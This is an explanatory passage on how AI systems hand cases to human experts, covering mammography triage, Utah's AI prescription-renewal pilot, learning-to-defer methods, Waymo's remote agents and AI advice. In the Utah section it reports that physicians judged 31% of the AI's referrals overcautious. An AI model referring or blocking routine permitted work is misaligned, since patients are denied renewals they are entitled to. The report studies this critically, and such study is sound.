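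ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of more than 55,000 women, comes closer to testing an AI on its own than MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms, so the researchers could compare several arrangements on the same women. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field. The AI alone found 246. That result is encouraging, particularly since the AI had to judge every mammogram and not just the easy ones. But the software came from a different company than MASAI's, radiologists discussed every suspicious case before recalling anyone, and the count left out cancers that appeared after screening.

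To judge Vara's new mode, a screening programme needs to know how many cancers occur among women whose mammograms the software marks as clearly normal, including cancers diagnosed later. Vara has monitored its cases since 2019 and may well have this figure. An independent certification body assessed the product, but Vara has not named it. A programme considering autonomous triage should ask Vara for the figure before relying on PRAIM.

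### What no misses in 3,000 cases can show

Suppose a clinic follows 3,000 women whose mammograms an AI has cleared and finds no missed cancers. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

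The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the AI misses no more than about 1 cancer in 1,000 cleared women. When no cancers are missed, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a miss.

Even one miss in the 3,000 cleared cases would raise the bound to about 1 in 630, so an AI that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, the clinic will find at least one miss 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that such an AI beats a limit of 1 in 1,000, the clinic would need nearly 20,000 cleared cases.

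Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on what radiologists achieve. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* analysed 129,385 Norwegian screening examinations. Screening found 739 cancers, and another 208 appeared between screenings, or 1.6 per 1,000 examinations. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. So it would be unfair to demand that an AI miss nothing. But women with clearly normal images ought to have a lower risk than the average woman with a normal screening result, so the limit for them should be well below 1.6 per 1,000.

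The number of women screened also matters. Vara says its platform handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If the AI cleared half of them and missed a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 it cleared, it would miss 125 cancers a month, though radiologists would have missed some of those too.

Comparing the AI with radiologists takes far more cases than checking it against a fixed limit. Suppose radiologists miss 0.5 cancers per 1,000 of these women and the AI misses 0.75. At the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 157,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few clinics could do this alone, so most would have to pool their results.

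Delayed harms also need longer follow-up. When the result letters go out, no one yet knows which cancers the AI missed. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that some studies of AI errors in mammography count only cancers that screening detected, while others follow women for 12 or 24 months. A company can release several new versions of its software in two years. PRAIM allowed updates during the study, as would happen in ordinary use, so by the time a clinic has a reliable miss rate, it may be using a different model.

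The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 cases are representative of future cases. If they all come from one clinic with one type of X-ray machine, they are weak evidence about a clinic that uses a different type.

### Returning a site to full reading

Vara addresses these problems with a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets each site's operating point, the cut-off for counting a mammogram as clearly normal. It then tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the state of the software, daily performance signals, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If a measure moves outside its defined limits, ATMON stops autonomous triage at that site and radiologists go back to reading every mammogram.

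Some of these signals reveal a problem quickly. If a clinic installs a new machine and the share of mammograms marked normal jumps from 60% to 75% overnight, staff can see that something is wrong before a missed cancer comes to light. A drop in the number of cancers detected takes longer to notice. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 12 cancers will find anywhere from 6 to 19 in about 95% of months by chance alone, so it could miss an extra one or two a month for a long time before the figure looked unusual. ATMON is therefore likely to catch a sudden fault much sooner than a small, steady increase in missed cancers.

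Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that EU law will require of such products from August 2028. However, the software triggers the switch, and radiologists become involved only when the work comes back to them.

A site that lets the AI clear some mammograms alone may not have enough radiologists to return to full reading. Suppose a site takes 5,000 mammograms a month and two radiologists read each one, for a total of 10,000 readings. If the AI clears 60% and two radiologists still read each of the others, the site needs only 4,000 readings. If it reduced its staff to match, a switch back to full reading would leave it 6,000 readings short every month, and women would wait longer for their results. Vara offers autonomous triage as a remedy for the shortage of radiologists, but the same shortage could make a return to full reading unworkable. A programme could keep some radiologists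 in reserve or arrange for other sites to help, but that would use up part of the saving.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is handing a medical decision to an AI in stages and gathering evidence along the way. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, which the law normally allows only licensed professionals to do. Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract.

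That contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), defines a narrow class of cases. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label or pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. The physicians' role shrinks in three phases.

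| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the contract requires.

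The contract lists rates that Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't specify how high or low any of them must be. The patient groups are also small. If all 250 patients in phase one received safe renewals, the rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 1 in 80. After another 1,000 patients without a dangerous renewal, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

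#### The first five months

Utah published results from its AI prescribing pilot in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the referrals overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

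The 91% is more informative than the 97%. Only renewals that the first physician had questioned went to a second physician, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send some approved renewals to a second physician. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. They judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it never asked about. Agreement between a physician and an AI also doesn't show what happened to the patient afterwards.

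State officials also report more reassuring findings. The State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation has begun. At about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system.

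In August the pilot was still in phase one, with physicians approving every renewal. The evidence so far therefore comes from the AI working with a physician, not from the AI deciding alone, and the evidence on Vara has the same gap. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce needless referrals, but the agreement rates from the first five months would no longer apply to the system patients use.

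#### What the doctors object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

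The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that physicians review every renewal in phase one and that the AI must prove safe in each phase before the next begins. These are good reasons not to stop phase one, but the board's worry applies mostly to the later phases.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected but not their blood tests, blood pressure or recent diagnoses, and that this information matters most for the chronic conditions the pilot covers. In the pilot's defence, the office fairly points out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records, and that by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. If the AI turns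 such patients away, some may stop taking their medicine.

The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their health records without requiring it. For blood thinners, it proposes asking patients about bleeding before each renewal and referring any "yes" to a physician. It also proposes regular visits and up-to-date laboratory results for these drugs. Its other proposals are to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to delete a clause in Doctronic's terms stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Officials have since removed a heart-rhythm drug from the list and report changes to the liability terms.

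Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The study in Doctronic's application tested the diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. It compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of them.

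In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list, including some injectable ones that it left out for safety. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's experiment also included pilots from Legion, Nolla and August. If Doctronic adds injectable drugs, the state could start them in phase one, with a physician approving each renewal, instead of relying on results from the original list.

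## Handing selected cases to a human expert

An AI that defers needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass on. In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians thought nearly a third of the AI's referrals were overcautious. Passing on the cases the AI is least confident about may not help, because a person could find them just as hard.

### Where a person helps most

Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claims to decide. It knows from earlier tests how often the AI and its caseworkers are right at each of three levels of AI confidence.

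| AI's confidence | Claims | AI is right | Caseworkers are right | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if caseworkers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,000 | 99% | 97% | 90 | 270 |
| 80% | 700 | 80% | 90% | 140 | 70 |
| 60% | 300 | 60% | 62% | 120 | 114 |

The AI alone would make 350 errors, and the caseworkers alone would make 454. If the AI decides the 9,000 claims it is confident about and caseworkers decide the other 1,000, they would make 274 errors in total. That is 76 fewer than the AI would make alone, and the claims with 80% confidence account for 70 of the 76.

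Now suppose the caseworkers have time for only 300 claims. Taking the 300 claims with the lowest confidence would prevent 6 errors, while taking 300 of the claims with 80% confidence would prevent 30.

The agency should therefore rank claims by how much more likely a person is to be right than the AI,

$$\text{gain from deferring} = P(\text{person right} \mid x) - P(\text{AI right} \mid x),$$

and work down the list until the caseworkers run out of time. With unlimited time, it would defer every claim whose gain exceeds $c/L$, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. A cut-off on the AI's confidence gives the same ranking only if the person's advantage grows steadily as that confidence falls.

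This is more likely when the person has information that the AI lacks. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, asked 800 people to assign patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with room for two patients each. Software assigned the patients it was most certain about and left the rest, between 5 and 20, to a participant, who had two minutes. With the best split, people and software together did better than either alone. But the researchers had deliberately given participants accurate figures for how likely each patient was to attend, and the software inaccurate ones.

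### Training an AI to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave the name "learning to defer" to methods that take the expert's strengths and weaknesses into account. Their example is an AI that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising a form without pigment. A system that defers based only on its own confidence would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty.

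They train the AI on the errors of the whole system. Let $s_i = 1$ if the AI passes case $i$ to the person and $s_i = 0$ if it decides. With $f$ for the AI's answer and $h$ for the person's, as before, the total loss is

$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + s_i\,\ell\big(y_i, h(x_i, z_i)\big) + s_i\,\gamma\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong one and $\gamma$ is the cost of asking. For each case, only the party that decides contributes a penalty. If the person's penalty were the same on every case, the last two terms would merge into a fixed cost of deferring, as in Chow's older model.

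Since $s_i$ is either 0 or 1, a small change to the AI usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't guide training. Madras and colleagues therefore replace $s_i$ with a probability of deferring during training. After training, the system defers when that probability exceeds one half. They can also add a penalty for unequal error rates between groups of people, because a biased decision maker should receive fewer cases from the group they treat badly. In their experiments with simulated people, deferral improved accuracy or fairness even when the simulated person was biased or inconsistent.

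#### An extra answer called "defer"

Training minimises a loss that stands in for the true number of errors, and a poorly chosen loss can produce the wrong rule however much data there is. A loss is "consistent" if minimising it perfectly would also minimise the true number of errors. The loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent, but Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found one that is, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

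They add "defer" to the list of possible answers. An AI that sorts X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" would then have three outputs, with shares $p_{\text{normal}}$, $p_{\text{abnormal}}$ and $p_{\text{defer}}$ that add up to one. For a training case with right answer $y$ and expert answer $m$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term is the usual one, which rewards the AI for putting a large share on the right answer. The second rewards it for putting a large share on "defer", but only if the expert was right.

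To see why this works, consider many similar cases. Let $\eta_k$ be the probability that answer $k$ is right, and $q$ the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is

$$-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k \;-\; q \log p_{\text{defer}},$$

which is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight:

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The denominators are equal, so "defer" gets the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. For a claim in the 80% group above, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for the two answers and 0.9 for deferring. Dividing each by their sum, 1.9, gives shares of 42%, 11% and 47%, so the AI defers. For a claim in the 99% group, the best answer gets 50.3% and "defer" gets 49.2%, so the AI decides.

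Training both parts together also lets the AI specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model that can only separate cases with a straight line, and an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither, but one trained along with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the best rule. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), training with these early losses may not find a perfect division of labour, even when the chosen family of models contains one. The estimates of how often the expert is right can also be badly calibrated. That matters if an agency wants to rank cases by how much they would gain from expert review, because a method may correctly decide whether to hand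 over each case and still put the 300 most useful claims in the wrong order.

#### Adding a router to a finished model

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out that specialisation has a drawback. Their example is online fraud detection, where analysts might review only 5% of purchases. An AI that has specialised in the other 95% is of little use on the purchases it normally defers, so it can't cover for the analysts when they are away, and its score doesn't help them when they are there.

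Two-stage methods avoid this by first training an AI to do well on all cases, then keeping it fixed while training a separate router to choose between the AI and the person. A hospital can use such a router with a product it is not allowed to modify. Because the AI can't adapt to the expert, the combination may in theory be less accurate. But for most organisations, an AI that still works when no expert is available is surely worth more than a slight gain in accuracy.

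### Several experts with limited time

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, covers teams of experts by adding one extra answer per expert, which hands the case to that expert. With three possible diagnoses and two doctors, the AI has five options. Choosing a doctor has a cost, which can combine a charge for the doctor's time with a penalty if the doctor is wrong.

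If one expert is the best at every type of case, a method that treats each case separately will send them all to her. Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one more case, and a stolen-card case and an account takeover are waiting. Ana is right on 95% of stolen-card cases and 90% of account takeovers, and Ben is right on 92% and 70%. Ana is better at both, but she should take the account takeover because her advantage over Ben is larger there. They would then get 1.82 cases right on average, compared with 1.65 if they swapped.

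*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that makes such choices for a whole queue. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. An optimiser assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. A manager can change the limits each morning without retraining the models. In tests with nine analysts, the system cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The analysts were synthetic because no large public dataset had several human answers per case. The researchers work mainly at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection.

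An organisation can instead fix the share of cases that the AI should decide. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* by adding a penalty during training whenever that share falls below a target, say 60%. Adjusting a general penalty for asking an expert is less reliable, because small changes can make the system defer everything or nothing. They also criticise the common practice of ranking all the test cases by how strongly the system favours deferring them, then moving the cutoff to plot a curve of results for different shares. A clinic can't choose its cutoff this way, because it has to route Monday's patients before it has seen Friday's. Their own method gave quite different curves when they trained it for 20% and for 60%, so a curve from a system trained for one target is a poor guide to a system trained for another.

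#### Routing without training

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, use conformal prediction instead of training a router. This method turns an AI's scores into a set of plausible answers. The user picks an error rate, such as 5%, and the method uses cases with known answers to determine how large the sets must be to contain the right answer 95% of the time.

If the set of labels for a photograph contains only "cat", the AI decides. If it contains "cat" and "dog", the system looks up how well each expert has told cats from dogs in the past and chooses the one with the best record. An expert who often confuses ships with lorries could still be the right choice. When an expert leaves, the organisation removes their record and keeps using the system.

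On two sets of everyday images, accuracy reached 99.6% and 99.4%, better than both the AI and the best expert. The experts the method consulted each labeled up to 11 times fewer images than under a rule that always chose the most accurate person. These results are probably optimistic because the researchers reported the error rate that worked best and estimated each expert's skill from all of that expert's other answers. Also, in one set, the people saw distorted images while the AI saw clean ones.

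A more serious limitation is that the method compares the experts only with each other, never with the AI. It would send all 300 claims in the 60% group to caseworkers, even though they would hardly improve on the AI. The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so the sets can be wrong more often for some kinds of cases than for others.

#### What each method needs to know

These methods differ most in the human answers they require.

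| Method | Expert answers |
|---|---|
| Cut-off on the AI's confidence | None |
| Learning to defer to one expert | That expert's answer on every training case |
| Learning to defer to several experts | Usually every expert's answer on every training case |
| DeCCaF | One expert's answer per case, with a record of who gave it |
| Conformal routing | A sample of each expert's past answers, which need not be on the same cases |

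All of them also need correct answers, if only to check the cut-off. With nine analysts and 10,000 training cases, the third row requires 90,000 reviews, or 7,500 hours of work at five minutes each, before the system defers any cases. Organisations seldom have such records because having several people answer the same case normally wastes their time.

Right answers can be just as scarce. A bank finds out whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through, so it can't tell how often its analysts were right to decline one. Zhang and colleagues make training possible without right answers by combining the experts' opinions with the AI's into a consensus. But a system that treats the consensus as the truth can't learn about mistakes that the experts and the AI all make.

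### CoDoC and the mammograms it passed on

The best-known medical example of such a router is CoDoC, which was designed to work with an AI that a hospital cannot change. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google and DeepMind, described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023.

CoDoC uses the AI's confidence score, not the image, to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or pass the case to the usual clinical process. It learns which scores to pass on from each past patient's score, clinicians' decision and true diagnosis. For every score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the AI do better, weighting missed disease against false alarms according to the hospital's priorities. This is much like measuring $V(x)$, except that the clinicians do not see the score.

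Only 243 of the 12,169 mammograms in the British training data showed cancer, so few cancers fell near any particular score. Several cut-offs would fit such data equally well, some only by luck. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores before setting the cut-offs for deferral.

The researchers tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England. Doctors had confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Two readers had assessed each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary.

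| Arrangement | Women with cancer it recalled | Women without cancer it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The third row shows the stronger result. CoDoC detected about as many cancers as two readers did, with around 200 fewer false alarms and 66% less work for clinicians. (The study's summary reports 25% fewer false alarms, but the percentages in the table imply about 20%.) In the last row, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than the two readers but also raised about 250 more false alarms. The researchers describe this performance on healthy women as "non-inferior" because they had allowed a difference of up to five percentage points, a large margin in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

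Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, with five commercial AI products. It reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of them. For the other two, they showed that no rule based on the confidence scores could have helped significantly. A hospital can check this on its own records before it pays for a router.

These results were all reconstructed from old records. The radiologists had read every mammogram in the ordinary way, without knowing that an AI would later sort them into cases to pass on and cases to withhold. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as "hypothetical". Results for an earlier system for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, were also reconstructed from old records. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of renal cancer in computed tomography* reports that this system classified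 clear cases and sent indeterminate ones to a pathologist, reducing pathologists' work by an estimated 57%.

There is still little prospective evidence. ChestLink and Vara's software both leave cases to radiologists in practice, but they select cases by how clearly normal the image looks, not by whether a radiologist would do better. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* followed patients as clinics used a free AI model called Mirai to speed up the evaluation of women at high risk. Being seen sooner may matter a great deal to these women, but the study doesn't test whether software can choose well between its own answer and a doctor's.

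### A car that asks for help

How quickly the expert must respond depends on the task. A radiologist can read a deferred mammogram the next day, but a driverless car that meets a row of traffic cones needs an answer while other drivers wait behind it.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has remote agents who assist its cars in difficult situations. The car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, along with its camera views. The agent can answer, indicate a lane to use or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. According to Waymo, the car's software stays in control throughout and can reject the agent's suggestion.

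This is an unusual kind of deferral, and the reverse of an advisory opinion, because the person's answer becomes an input to the machine's decision: $d = f(x, h(x,z))$. Time pressure is a good reason for this design. An agent who has just opened the video needs a few seconds to understand the scene, and the connection adds a delay, so handing that person the steering wheel in the middle of a junction would be dangerous.

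In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. If each question took a minute, 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. That rate may be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times and places.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests. Hiring enough agents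 to handle such a peak would have left most of them idle the rest of the time.

The agent can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, prompted an agent to say whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The signals were on, but the agent answered no and the car passed the stopped bus, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board. An organisation therefore has to measure its agents' accuracy under the time pressure they face in real cases.

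#### Queues

Waiting times grow long before the staff are outnumbered. Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of arrivals per hour and $\mu$ the number the reviewer can handle. With 10 arrivals an hour, a case waits 25 minutes on average. With 11, it waits 55 minutes. A slightly more cautious AI can therefore double the delay for everyone, including the people whose cases most needed a reviewer.

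Ranking cases by gain helps because the reviewer then spends a busy hour on those where review matters most. The system also needs a rule for cases that nobody reaches in time. A bank can let the AI decide those cases if it still performs adequately on them, and a clinic can let them wait until the next day. A self-driving car can stop, but stopping may be dangerous, so its designers have to decide in advance where it should stop.

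### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

When the AI is confident and wrong, it doesn't defer, so the expert has no chance to catch the error. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which lie close to the boundary between two answers, from unfamiliar ones, which lie far from anything in the training data. A confidence score is designed to pick out ambiguous cases, but it may be very high for an unfamiliar one.

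Suppose the benefits agency introduces a new form that records income per week instead of per month. Among the 9,000 claims with 99% confidence, which no caseworker sees, 200 arrive on the new form, and the AI gets only 70% of those right. It makes 60 errors on them instead of 2, and the 58 extra errors cancel most of the 76 that deferral had prevented.

The usual remedy is a separate check that compares each case with the training data and defers it if it looks too different, however confident the AI is. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds its prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. Such a check has to be tuned, since almost every case is unusual in some harmless way, and a strict setting would send the reviewers too many cases. The reviewer may also be unfamiliar with the case. A caseworker who has never seen the new form might make the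 same mistake as the AI, though she can ask someone about it.

A change in the cases can also make the router less reliable, because it learned who does better under the old conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how reliable the system's knowledge is and switching to a different deferral policy when that knowledge is poor. The paper's two methods did better than existing ones in fraud detection. An agency with a new form could apply a simple version of this idea by sending every claim on that form to caseworkers until there are enough results to compare.

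### Experts whose accuracy changes

Most routers treat the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the images without cancer in the early morning, but only 71.7% by late morning. In the agency's example, a ten-point drop in the expert's accuracy on the claims with 80% confidence would eliminate the benefit of deferring them.

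One router takes account of time and of whether the expert's recent answers were right. It hands over more cases while the expert is doing well and keeps more for the AI when the expert tires. It was tested on images of everyday objects, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people. The system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the person whose accuracy changed most, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest gain. The gains were similar in tests that used the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

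Nearly all of the improvement came from knowing the expert's usual pattern over time. Withholding feedback about recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points, though feedback was more useful when the simulated expert departed from the usual pattern. The small reduction matters because such feedback is often unavailable. A screening clinic may not learn for two years whether a radiologist was right to clear a woman, which is too late to help assign cases during that shift. A hospital could perhaps get much of the benefit from a timetable that sends fewer cases late in a shift, or from better breaks.

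The chest X-ray results are less certain. Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist from published fatigue curves and exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to compare. They have not tested the system with working clinicians. They also warn that a record of each person's accuracy by the hour could be used to monitor staff, and that deferring less to tired experts will leave more decisions to the AI, reducing human oversight. If the system stops deferring to someone altogether, it cannot detect that they have recovered, so it needs to send them an occasional case to check.

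### Experts who see only the hard cases

Once deferral begins, the organisation collects human answers only on the cases it defers. Leitão and colleagues point out that this makes the router hard to update. If the AI improves or the fraudsters change their methods, nobody knows how well analysts would judge the purchases they no longer see. Mozannar and Sontag had suggested filling in missing answers with a model of the expert, but a model trained only on difficult cases may be badly wrong about easy ones.

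Selecting cases may also change how experts judge them. In the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, 0.67% of the images show cancer, but with a cut-off of 0.5% the share rises to 5.8% among those the radiologist reads. Her sense of when to recall a woman comes from years of reading mostly normal images, and it may not suit the new mix. She might recall too few women at first and, once she has adjusted, too many if the clinic goes back to full reading. Her old accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to her accuracy on deferred cases.

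Adding a random sample of the AI's confident cases to the reviewer's queue, without marking them, remedies both problems. It shows how people do on ordinary cases, gives reviewers regular practice with them and may reveal confident errors that no score would flag. It also takes scarce review time. If the agency's caseworkers can review 300 claims and spend 100 of those reviews on the sample, they prevent about 10 fewer errors among the claims with 80% confidence. They would also add about two errors if their answers replaced the AI's on the sampled claims, since the AI is more accurate there. The agency can avoid those two errors by letting the AI's decision stand unless a second caseworker, who hasn't seen either answer, agrees with the first.

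## Using the AI as an additional opinion

A second caseworker is a useful check because she reaches her answer without seeing anyone else's. A caseworker advised by an AI lacks that independence because she sees its opinion before she decides. This arrangement is popular because it needs only one person and leaves her in charge, at least formally. The advice may not always help, even though she can ignore it when it is bad.

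The value of an AI's opinion depends on what the decision-maker does when she and the AI disagree. Designers can try to influence this by changing when the advice appears, how often it appears and what form it takes, such as a bare verdict, a probability, an explanation or a shortlist.

### Advice or a tiebreaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared advice with a form of independent readings they call the hybrid confirmation tree. For example, a dermatologist and an AI judge a mole separately, and if they disagree, a second dermatologist who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

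The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. Each dataset had answers from people with and without AI advice. The researchers paired up the unaided answers and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

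The difference comes from the third of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | Final answer right, with advice | Final answer right, with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. In 100 cases, underreliance therefore caused about 14 errors and overreliance about 3. The tiebreakers sided with a correct AI twice as often, probably because they had no earlier answer to defend. They were much worse at rejecting a wrong AI, since a mole that misleads the AI often misleads a dermatologist too. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so accepting correct advice mattered more than rejecting wrong advice.

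An adviser's audience can fail by accepting too little advice overall or by being unable to tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues separate these with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let $HR$ be the share of correct advice that people accept when it contradicts them, and $FAR$ the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

$$d' = z(HR) - z(FAR), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(HR) + z(FAR)\big],$$

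where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means that people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a positive $c$ means that they are reluctant to take any. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so people had both problems.

The remedy depends on which problem is larger. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. On a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they would have needed to get much better at recognising the AI's mistakes, which is harder to teach.

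The tree used a second person in 22% of cases for the book reviews and 49% for the hotel reviews. With the pooled gain of 4.45 points and a tiebreak in a third of cases, the tree is worth the extra labour if an error costs more than about seven times as much as the second person's judgement.

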